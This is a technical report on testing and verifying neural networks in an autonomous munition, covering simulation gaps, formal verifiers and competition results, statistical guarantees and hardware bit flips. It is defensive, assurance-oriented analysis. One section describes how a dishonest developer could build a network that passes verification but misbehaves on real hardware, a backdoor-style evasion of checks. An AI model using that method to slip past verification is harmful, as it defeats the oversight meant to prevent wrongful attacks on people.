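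In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues ran a self-driving car through the same scenarios in simulation and on a Californian test track. Roughly six in ten of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine in ten of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. These results come from one car and few runs. The 2026 infrared experiment by Eker and colleagues gives indirect evidence of how much artificial data differ from real data. Adding artificial infrared pictures to the training data recovered only about half as much accuracy as adding real ones, so the artificial pictures evidently lacked something that the detector needed. Militaries have published hardly any comparisons of simulated and real results for target recognition in weapons.

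### Real flights

Cummings warns that relying on simulation alone for AI in weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights, and she wants governments to build physical test ranges for AI and agree on common test procedures. Her argument draws on self-driving cars, but it also applies to the munition, and is stronger there because a few real tests can check the figure on which the simulated estimate depends. About 100 real passes over different harvesters would show, to within ten percentage points, whether the munition attacks half of them, which is far less work than millions of flights.

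Much of this testing can be done without a munition. A military can mount the same camera and network on an ordinary aircraft, fly it over farms and towns in peacetime, and record what the network would have attacked. Everything below is a non-target, so every decision to attack is an error, and the flight hours cost much less than hours on a test range. These flights cannot supply smoke, burning vehicles, camouflage or decoys. A range can supply some of these, but its staff have to guess what an opponent will do.

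A range also becomes a worse test once developers know it well. Each time they add pictures of a failure there to the training data, the network gets better at that range, and its next score will overstate how well it does elsewhere. Testers can prevent this by keeping some sites and vehicles secret from the developers and replacing them after use, so they need a budget for new terrain and targets as long as anyone keeps retraining the network.

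## What can mathematical proof show about a neural network?

Test flights can miss a rare pattern that an enemy could later paint on a bus to make the munition attack it. A proof could rule out such patterns for every picture in a stated set. For about ten years, researchers have been writing verifiers, programs that attempt such proofs for neural networks. Verifiers have improved greatly, but they can still prove only much narrower claims than "this munition attacks only armoured vehicles".

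### What a verifier has to decide

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to determine whether the network's output has that property for every input in the set. For the munition, the set might consist of one picture of a bus and every version of it in which each pixel is at most 1/255 brighter or darker (one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale). The property might be that the score stays below 5. The verifier either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the property), or stops without an answer.

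Such proofs are possible because networks consist of simple parts. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. This replacement step is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Once the sign of every ReLU's input is known, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. An exact method can therefore go through all the cases one by one, but the number of cases doubles with each ReLU, so 300 ReLUs give 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

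In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, an exact method that avoids most of these cases. Reluplex extends a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It allows values to violate the ReLU rule at first and repairs them later, splitting a ReLU into two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

They tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system relied on a large lookup table, and engineers had proposed neural networks as a compressed version of it (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*). Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. One of the ten properties is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight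 ahead and approaching. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some runs never finished.

No verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the verification problem is NP-complete. This means it is as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. Researchers can translate a logic puzzle into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

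### Bounds instead of cases

Most current verifiers begin with a cheaper approach. They calculate limits that the output cannot exceed, and if even the worst limit satisfies the property, the proof is complete. Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want to prove that y is positive. The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 has the same bounds. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The lower bound on y is therefore 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the upper bound is 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7. Because the lower bound is negative, this method cannot prove that y is positive.

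But y can never actually be −0.1. That would require h₁ to be 0.3, which happens only if x₁ is 0.9, and h₂ to be 0.7, which happens only if x₁ is 1.1. The method lost the information that both units use the same x₁. A better method keeps the formulas and inserts the limits at the end:

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 − 2x₂

The two x₁ terms cancel, and y lies between 0.1 and 0.5. This proves the property.

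### Branch and bound

The example was easy because both ReLUs were always on. If x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 1.1, both sums range from −0.2 to 0.7, and either ReLU may be on or off. The verifier can replace each ReLU with straight lines that bound it. ReLU(z) is never below αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1, and in this range it is never above (7/9)(z + 0.2). Using the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂ gives

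y ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) − (7/9)(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) + 0.3

With α = 1, the lowest value of the right-hand side is about −0.056. The best choice, α = 7/9, raises it to −0.011, which is still slightly too low for a proof.

The verifier then splits the problem according to whether the second ReLU is on or off. If it is off, h₂ is 0 and y is at least 0.3. If it is on, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, and because h₁ is never below x₁ − x₂, y is at least 1.3 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. The property holds in both halves, so it holds everywhere, and the proof needed two cases instead of four. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound. If the bounds don't prove the property in one half, the verifier splits that half again, and in the worst case it checks every case.

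The leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, works this way. A team led from the University of Illinois develops it. "Alpha" refers to the slopes, which the program tunes automatically, and "beta" to how it includes the splits in the bounds. The program runs on graphics processors, which can handle many parts of the problem at once.

### The 2026 competition

Verifiers compete every year on the same problems and equally expensive hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part, up from the seven that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Alpha-beta-CROWN won both times. In the main part of the 2026 competition it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%,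 with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Object detection (reduced YOLOv2) | not stated | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
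| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu problems that once took days now have a time limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186 of them.

The 94% figure is a poor measure of how much of a network's behaviour is provable, because it depends on the choice of problems. Almost a third of them came from a single task with tiny networks of about 4,000 parameters, and without that task the share falls to 91%. The people who proposed the problems also removed many that were too easy. For one set, they chose hard problems, and the winner solved 38 of 60.

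Militaries do not publish the sizes of the networks in their weapons, so civilian detectors have to serve as a guide. YOLO11, which Liezenga and colleagues tested on recordings of tanks, comes in versions with roughly 3 to 57 million parameters and normally takes colour pictures of 640 × 640 pixels, or 1.2 million input values. The competition included VGG-16, which has more parameters than any version of YOLO11, and the winner proved all 18 properties it faced for that network, some of which allowed changes to every pixel. This result goes somewhat beyond the limits that Bensalem and colleagues described in 2023, when they wrote that verifiers were limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of inputs that could vary.

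Detection is harder to compare. The competition's YOLO network has a much smaller core than the original, and the munition's thermal camera produces 40 times as many values as that network can take. The Collins Aerospace network is the only one in the table with as many inputs as a modern detector, and all six properties the tools checked on it were false. Six properties are too few to generalise from, but nothing yet suggests that anyone can routinely prove useful properties of a full-sized detector.

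### Networks that are easier to prove

Developers can train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but this makes the network less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six such networks. One of them, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, classified 83.5% of the unchanged test pictures correctly, while ordinary networks get well over 95% right. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and a verifier could prove that the answer stays correct under those larger changes for only 35.5%.

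In the simplified calculation about attacks on the munition, a change of 0.01 per pixel, or about 2.6/255, was enough to lift a non-target above the threshold. Even against slightly smaller changes, there is no proof for a third of the better network's pictures, while the munition is allowed to misjudge only one non-target in 200,000. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the munition makes only one yes-or-no decision, but the gap is very wide.

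### When the proof is wrong

A verifier is also software and can have bugs, and a false proof may be worse than none. A sound verifier never reports a proof of something false. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong result or a missing counterexample. One tool, Agate, received 955, many probably because a bug spoiled its counterexamples, which is less dangerous than a false proof. The winner received one penalty, on a set of problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual searches rarely find them.

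The competition cannot detect every false proof, because nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance and a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 problems with image networks, the tool ACT claimed 200 proofs and alpha-beta-CROWN claimed 123. ACT finished tenth overall and had ten penalties elsewhere in the competition. Its 200 proofs may all be valid, but the competition could not confirm this because the designers had removed nearly all the problems with findable counterexamples.

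The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. This result comes from testing, so it does not prove that Vibecheck is always right. It would be safer for a verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program could check each step. The competition's organisers want to require this eventually, and an authority that relied on a verifier's proofs for a weapon should require it now.

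Rounding is a second source of false proofs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the weapon's processor rounds after every step. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the processor adds the 1 first, and 1 if it subtracts first. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that violated properties a verifier had supposedly proved. They also built networks that caused another type of verifier to give wrong results.

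An honest developer can guard against rounding errors by proving that the output clears the required limit by a margin. The proof above shows that y is at least 0.1, and a single rounding step in 32-bit arithmetic changes a number by less than one part in ten million, so rounding cannot make y negative in such a small network. In a large network, the verifier has to add up the possible rounding errors and include them in the bounds. PyRAT, one of the competitors, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

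A dishonest developer is a harder problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the network on the actual hardware differs mathematically from the one in the proof, because the order of additions depends on the hardware and software that run it. A developer could design a network to behave well when the additions are done in one order and badly when they are done in another, and a proof about real numbers would not reveal this. Verifying with more digits does not help unless the weapon also calculates with more digits.

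Weapons with small processors may convert a network's weights to 8-bit whole numbers to save power. This changes the weights slightly, so a proof about the original network does not apply to the converted one. But a verifier can work on the converted network directly, because whole-number addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. A proof about either network assumes that the weights in the weapon's memory are the ones the verifier examined, and a single flipped bit makes that assumption false.

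### What the proved properties say

Most properties of image networks in the competition concern local robustness, which means that the network must give the same answer for every version of a given picture in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. If each of the thermal camera's 327,680 pixels can stay the same or change by one brightness step up or down, a single proof covers 3³²⁷⁶⁸⁰ pictures. That number has about 156,000 digits, so no test could cover them all. But the number of all possible pictures has 789,000 digits, and the pictures in the proof all look the same to a person. After the munition flies for another tenth of a second, the bus has shifted in the frame and many pixels have changed by more than one step, so the proof no longer applies.

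Robustness also doesn't mean that the answer is right. If the network wrongly gives a harvester a score of 7, a verifier may be able to prove that every slightly altered picture of the harvester also scores above 5, which means the network makes the same mistake on all of them. People have to supply the correct answer for each picture, so gaps and errors in their labels carry over into the proof.

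In the competition's YOLO task, at least one box must still identify the original object after the change, which protects against losing a target. To prevent false engagements, a verifier would instead have to prove that no box scores above the threshold anywhere in a picture without targets. The same methods apply, but developers would need a separate proof for every picture.

A commander wants a proof that covers all pictures of harvesters, or ideally all pictures of anything that is not a lawful target. But a verifier needs the set of inputs as a formula, and nobody can write one for the pixel values that show a harvester. Lawfulness is even harder to express as a formula, because it often depends on facts that no camera records. For example, a tank whose crew is surrendering may look just like one that is about to fire.

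Some researchers verify networks against changes in the scene instead of changes to pixels. One task in the competition, MetaRoom, covers every picture a camera could take while moving slightly through a room. The winner solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements were very small, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a munition diving at 50 metres per second covers in a fifth of a microsecond.

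In another task, one network draws pictures of a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as one network with only five inputs, so it can cover a whole range of distances and surroundings. The winner proved the property in eight of the 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. This approach is more promising for weapons because its properties describe the world. But the proof covers only scenes the first network can draw, so it leaves out harvesters if that network never learned to draw them.

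ACAS Xu doesn't have this difficulty, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and engineers can write a formula for "straight ahead and approaching". In a weapon, proof is therefore most practical for small networks with similar inputs, such as one that steers. The detector, which causes most of the concern about false engagements, is among the components least suited to proof.

### Proofs about the whole control loop

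When a network steers an aircraft, its output affects its next input. To prove that the aircraft never collides, a verifier must calculate every output the network could give for the possible current positions, then every position those outputs could lead to, and repeat from there. The calculated bounds get looser with each round. If this looseness widened the set of positions by 10% each round, the set would be about 117 times too wide after 50 rounds, and the proof would probably fail even for a safe controller.

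Sasaki and colleagues describe a separate 2026 competition for such proofs, in which four tools worked on 12 problems. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's speed. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the verifier must prove that the distance between the cars stays safe for five seconds, or 50 rounds. The controllers in these problems are far smaller than an image network, and they receive speeds and distances instead of pictures.

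Most proofs about the ACAS Xu networks concern single advisories, and even correct proofs of this kind do not guarantee that the whole loop is safe. Bak and Tran analysed whether the aircraft could collide. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier situations could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, a pilot or autopilot that follows every advisory at once, ideal manoeuvres and another aircraft that only flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found the early prototype unsafe.

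A proof about the whole control loop also needs equations for everything outside the network. Engineers have good equations for a munition's flight. If the munition steers by camera, the proof also needs equations that predict what the camera sees after every turn, over any terrain, and nobody has those. Xiang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that verifying every part of an autonomous system was unrealistic, and they saw more promise in monitors that enforce a few proved limits while the system runs.

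### Guarantees with a probability attached

If a network is too large for proof, developers can settle for a statistical guarantee, which only requires running the network many times. Bensalem and colleagues recommend this approach for learned components in general. Two widely used methods protect against different things.

Randomized smoothing, in the form that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, changes how the network is used. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the picture hardly affects this vote, because the noisy copies of the old and new pictures largely overlap. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least *p* (more than one half), the vote provably stays the same for every change smaller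 than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share *p* of the values lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is 99%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is 0.58. If the change is spread evenly over the munition's 327,680 pixels, each pixel can change by 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness step and a tenth of the change in the earlier attack. If an enemy paints a patch that fills 1,000 pixels, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.018 in each, far less than any visible paint would cause.

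The guarantee holds against the worst possible change within R, but only if the weapon actually uses the vote and draws the noise as the formula assumes. Developers also have to estimate *p* from a sample, which leaves a small chance of error. Processing 100,000 noisy copies of a single picture at a hundredth of a second each takes 17 minutes. That is feasible in a laboratory, but in flight the munition would have time for only a few copies, which would give a much weaker guarantee. The noise may also hide a distant vehicle only a few pixels wide.

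Conformal prediction represents a network's uncertainty as a list of possible labels. Testers take, for example, 999 labelled pictures not used in training and calculate how poorly the network's output fits the correct label for each. They sort these misfit values from smallest to largest and use the 990th as a threshold. For a new picture, the software lists every label whose misfit is no larger than the threshold. The list contains the correct label with a probability of at least 99%, however bad the network is. A bad network produces longer lists, and a munition could hold its attack whenever the list includes anything besides "armoured vehicle".

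The same idea can set the munition's threshold. If testers collect *n* non-targets and set the threshold at the highest score among them, the chance that a new non-target scores higher is at most 1/(*n* + 1). Meeting the limit of one in 200,000 therefore takes 199,999 non-targets, a third of the 599,000 in the zero-failure test. This method needs fewer non-targets because its guarantee is weaker. The limit is met only on average over all the collections the testers might have gathered, and about 37% of those collections would produce a threshold that new non-targets exceed more often than the limit allows. If the collection includes a harvester with a score of 7, the threshold rises to 7 and the munition misses 84% of its targets.

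Conformal prediction assumes that the new object comes from the same mix as the collected ones, which statisticians call being exchangeable. Moving the munition from desert to farmland breaks this assumption, and so does an enemy who chooses what the camera sees. Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, use conformal prediction for networks too large for their exact calculations. The results then apply to random changes to a picture, but not to changes an attacker chooses.

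## What do random hardware faults do to a neural network?

A physical fault in the electronics can change a network's weights after the proofs and test flights are complete, or make the processor miscalculate even when the weights are correct. Engineers can estimate how often such faults happen, but the harm depends on which bit they hit.

### Where the faults come from

A computer stores each bit as a small electric charge or as the state of a tiny circuit. Cosmic rays that hit the upper atmosphere release showers of neutrons, some of which reach the ground. If a neutron strikes a silicon atom in a chip, the fragments leave a trail of charge, and enough charge flips a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging can have the same effect. These faults are called soft errors because they don't damage the circuit, and they disappear when the software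 next writes to that location. Low voltage makes soft errors more likely because less charge is needed to flip a bit.

*Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes such transient faults from permanent and intermittent ones. A permanent fault lasts until someone replaces the part. Heat and years of use can break a wire inside a chip, for example, so that one bit reads 0 whatever the software writes. An intermittent fault comes and goes. A solder joint that cracked during transport may lose contact only when the munition's engine vibrates, so a workbench test would not detect the fault. Manufacturing defects can cause either kind, and some chips pass every factory test but give wrong results for a few specific numbers.

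The rate of soft errors depends strongly on altitude. At sea level in New York, about 13 high-energy neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour. The number is roughly ten times higher at 3,000 metres and several hundred times higher at the cruising altitude of an airliner. The Earth's magnetic field deflects many of the incoming particles, but less effectively near the poles.

Solar storms add very different amounts to this background. *Last Year's Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation* (Lee, 2026) reports that an event on 11 November 2025, the largest of its kind in almost 20 years, raised the radiation on a transatlantic flight by 43%. That increase is small compared with the effect of altitude. But Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* reports a University of Surrey estimate that the most intense storm studied would have given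 people on such a flight a dose of 5 to 10 millisieverts. An ordinary crossing gives them roughly 0.05 millisieverts.

Above the atmosphere, protons and heavier particles strike electronics directly. A missile that passes through space spends only minutes there, whereas a satellite has to work for years. A nuclear explosion produces a pulse of gamma rays and neutrons that can upset or destroy many circuits almost at once. A failure rate per hour doesn't describe such an event, and the pulse reaches a spare processor as well as the main one.

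### One flipped bit

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which consists of one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Apart from a few special cases, the size of the number is

(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126, which gives 2⁻¹. A single flip changes the weight as follows:

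| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Most of these changes are harmless in a network with millions of weights, but the last may not be. Trained weights are nearly always between −2 and 2, and every number in that range has 0 as its highest exponent bit. Almost every weight therefore has one bit out of 32 that can make it enormous if flipped.

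Suppose a unit in the munition's network multiplies the weight of 0.5 by an input of 0.8, which gives 0.4. Its other inputs add −0.1, so the sum is 0.3, and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. After the bit flip, the product is about 1.4 × 10³⁸ instead of 0.4.

The network can still mask this error. If the input is 0 instead of 0.8, as is common after a ReLU, the product is still 0. If the next layer multiplies the huge value only by negative weights, its sums become hugely negative and the ReLUs replace them with 0. The network then loses some information but may still give the right answer.

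The program may also crash. A 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so if the next layer multiplies the value by 3, the result becomes "infinity". If a later unit subtracts infinity from infinity, the result is NaN ("not a number"). A detector also calculates where to draw a box around each object. If the program uses a NaN or an absurdly large coordinate to look up pixels, it may crash by trying to read memory that doesn't belong to it.

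The most dangerous outcome is a silent misclassification. If the huge value reaches the "armoured vehicle" score through positive weights, every picture that activates the faulty unit gets an enormous score. On a display that runs from 0 to 1, the operator would see 1.00, which looks like a confident detection. The munition could then attack the first object in view.

The effect of a NaN can depend on how a programmer wrote one line of code. The munition attacks if `score > 5`. Any such comparison with a NaN is false, so the munition holds fire if the score is a NaN. If the programmer had instead written "hold fire if the score is 5 or less, otherwise attack", the munition would behave the same way for ordinary numbers but would attack if the score were a NaN.

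A network with 8-bit whole-number weights is less vulnerable to bit flips. The number 64 is 01000000 in binary, and flipping the first bit, which counts as −128, gives 11000000, or −64. If 64 stands for a weight of 0.5, the flip changes the product from 0.4 to −0.4 and the unit's sum from 0.3 to −0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0. Because this is one unit among thousands, the score might move from 6.0 to 5.9, which matters only for objects close to the threshold. A flip can't change an 8-bit weight by more than 128 steps, so a damaged weight can't produce an infinity or a NaN.

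The munition also stores instructions and settings, including scaling factors. After each layer, an 8-bit network divides its sums by a scaling factor to fit them back into eight bits, and one wrong factor can distort the whole layer. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei took a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, flipped bits one at a time in its file of about 47,000 bits, and ran each damaged version on a commercial AI chip from AMD. Between a fifth and a quarter of the flips crashed the program, froze the system or noticeably reduced accuracy. A flip in a scaling factor could reduce the network to guessing. The share of harmful flips would probably be much smaller in a full-sized detector, where millions of weights outnumber the instructions and settings, but the detector would still have these critical bits.

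### Faults in driving software

Engineers study such effects by fault injection, deliberately changing bits and recording what happens. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues did this with two driving systems in a simulator. The first, Learning by Cheating (LBC), is a research system that drives without human help. The second, OpenPilot, is driver-assistance software that works in more than 250 car models and hands control back to the driver when its checks find a problem.

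Before each run, the researchers flipped two bits in a single weight and left them flipped for the whole drive. They chose the weight at random or from those with the greatest influence on the network's accuracy. They defined a hazard as leaving the lane by too much or, for OpenPilot, following another car too closely.

| Damaged weight | LBC: runs with a crash | OpenPilot: runs with a hazard | OpenPilot: runs with a crash |
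|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 5.9% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| One of the 500 most important | 12% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| One of the 50 most important | 14% | 22.7% | 0.5% |

About 94% of the random faults caused no crash in LBC, even though each fault persisted. The remaining 5.9% is close to 2 in 32, the chance that two flipped bits include the highest exponent bit. The match may be a coincidence, but in separate single-flip runs, Schmedding and colleagues found that flipping exponent bits caused far more hazards than flipping fraction bits.

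OpenPilot rarely crashed, partly because it returned control to the driver in about a fifth of the runs with faults. LBC had no checks that would do this, and every hazard ended in a crash. A munition that attacks without an operator's confirmation is more like LBC in this respect.

Nobody can test every possible fault in a large system this way. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues counted 74 million weights in the image networks of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Those weights contain about 2.4 billion bits, and testing a fault in each bit for one second would take 75 years. Random samples easily miss the dangerous faults. In 2019 Saurabh Jha and colleagues injected random faults into driving software from Baidu and NVIDIA for several weeks without finding a safety-critical one. When they used a learned model to choose the faults, they found 561 safety-critical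 faults in under four hours. As in adaptive stress testing, this count is not a failure rate, because the faults were not chosen at random.

### Why common tools understate the damage

Popular fault-injection tools such as PyTorchFI and TensorFI flip bits in the software version of a network and treat every number in it as equally likely to be hit. But in a real chip, radiation hits flip-flops, the small circuits that hold values in current use, and a value that stays in the chip longer is more likely to be hit. In *Thales*, Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) calculated that a weight in the first layer of the object detector YOLOv3 is about 60 times more likely to suffer a fault than one in the twelfth.

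They then estimated how much accuracy a network loses on average once a fault has occurred. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, the usual method gave a loss of 0.7%, while theirs gave 11.4%. For YOLOv3, the estimates were 1.2 points and 8.2%. To check their fault probabilities, they injected more than 2.6 billion faults into a detailed chip simulation, and the results agreed closely.

The finding is less alarming for false engagements than it looks from these numbers, because the damage that the usual tools miss consists mainly of crashes instead of wrong answers. Those tools ignore control flip-flops, which determine what the chip does next. A fault there generally crashes the chip, and Tyagi and colleagues count a crash as zero accuracy. When they left out control faults, their results were slightly better than those of the usual tools. If the network crashes during the search, the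 munition misses its target. A crash during the final dive is worse, because the munition may no longer be able to recognise a mistake and break off.

### Chips in a neutron beam

Fault injection shows what a fault does but not how often it happens. Researchers measure both by placing working chips in the beam of a particle accelerator that produces neutrons much faster than nature does. In 2018 Fernando dos Santos and colleagues exposed three generations of NVIDIA graphics processors to neutrons while they ran image-processing networks. A single fault often spread to many parallel calculations. Error-correcting memory greatly reduced the number of wrong outputs, but not the number of errors serious enough to affect safety.

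In 2022, Rubens Rech Junior and colleagues tested Google's Coral chip, a small processor for cameras and similar devices. They exposed it to as many high-energy neutrons as it would receive in more than 30 million years at sea level. The chip made many errors, but most changed the numbers inside the network only slightly and did not affect its detections or classifications. This agrees with the driving experiments, in which the networks masked most faults. Neither beam experiment used a weapon's processor, and error rates can differ considerably between chips.

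### Wrong answers in data centres

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that triggers no error signal. It is easiest to study in data centres, where companies run huge numbers of identical processors. *Robust AI* describes a case at Facebook in which valid files sometimes appeared to have a size of zero, so the software failed to decompress them and data went missing. Engineers traced the problem to a single processor core. When it calculated 1.1⁵³ and dropped the decimals, it returned 0 instead of 156, although it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly.

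This was a hardware defect, so the error recurred with the same numbers, whereas a soft error disappears when the software rewrites the bit. Google engineers reported in 2021 that they found a few cores with such defects per several thousand machines. Alibaba tested more than a million processors and found in 2023 that about 3.6 in 10,000 silently corrupted data.

The same problem affects the training of transformers, the type of network behind language models and many newer image models. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors. It attributed six to silent data corruption, but that count excludes any corruption that went undetected.

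In 2025 Jeffrey Ma and colleagues trained language models on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for silently making errors, and compared the results with those from healthy machines. Most of the errors were small, but the models sometimes ended up with different weights, and on some machines the training loss suddenly jumped.

A random hardware fault during training can become a systematic fault in a weapon. If a defective processor corrupts the training of a munition's network, every copy of the munition receives the same damaged weights. The damage may not matter, and tests of the finished network can reveal it like any other training error.

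### The Airbus grounding of 2025

A recent aviation incident shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a suspected bit flip. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa, Florida. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports that, according to US investigators, 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries.

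According to preliminary American data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, published by France's air accident investigation agency, BEA, the aircraft pitched nose-down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably happened during a switchover involving an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of the computers that move the control surfaces to tilt the aircraft up, down and sideways.

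On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of a recent event showed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The company asked airlines to take immediate precautions, and Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need a fix. European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day. Affected aircraft could not carry passengers again until mechanics had replaced or modified every version L104 ELAC.

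The regulators were more cautious about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency order in July 2026, calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor". Neither it nor the American version, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), mentions radiation. The FAA directive covers 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. Both directives warn that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can withstand.

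Nautilus linked the incident to the solar activity that produced bright auroras over the United States late that year. But the major event that Lee describes took place on 11 November, 12 days after the flight. A cosmic ray could still have flipped a bit at that altitude without a solar storm. Airbus's explanation is plausible, but these official documents do not establish it.

If Airbus is right, a random fault would have exposed a systematic one in the L104 version of the computer. Radiation can reach every A320, yet the regulators required the replacement of only that version, and accepted an L103+ version in its place. The aircraft had several kilometres of air below it, and its autopilot recovered within seconds. A munition diving at 50 metres per second covers 200 to 250 metres in that time.

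### How many faults the munition can expect

Suppose the electronics that hold the munition's network have a soft-error rate of 10,000 FIT, or one upset per 100,000 hours.

| Use | Powered hours | Expected upsets |
|---|---|---|
| One flight | 0.5 | 0.000005 |
| 10,000 flights | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| Ten years in powered memory, never rewritten | 87,600 | 0.9 |

The munition's failure budget allows one false engagement per 1,000 flights, with a tenth of that reserved for hardware faults. Even if every soft error in flight caused a false engagement, these errors would use only a twentieth of the hardware share. Most soft errors are harmless, so the true fraction is probably far smaller. On a short, low flight, mistakes by an undamaged network are therefore a much greater danger than cosmic rays.

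The comparison depends on altitude. If neutrons cause all the upsets and 10,000 FIT is the rate at sea level, a flight at 3,000 metres would have about ten times as many upsets as one at sea level, equal to half the hardware share. At an airliner's altitude, it would have 300 times as many, or 0.0015 upsets per flight, which would exceed the entire budget if every upset caused a false engagement.

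Storage matters even more. If the weights sat in powered memory for ten years and nobody rewrote them, about 58% of the munitions would have at least one flipped bit before take-off. If 5.9% of upsets did serious damage, the rate for random double flips in LBC, about one munition in 20 would fly with a seriously damaged network. Some of these munitions would miss their targets instead of attacking the wrong ones, but the rate of false engagements could still exceed the limit of one in 1,000.

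Designers can avoid most of this. A munition in a depot is normally switched off, and the network's weights are stored in flash memory, which keeps data without power. Flash loses charge over time, and faster in heat, so the software should check the weights each time it loads them.

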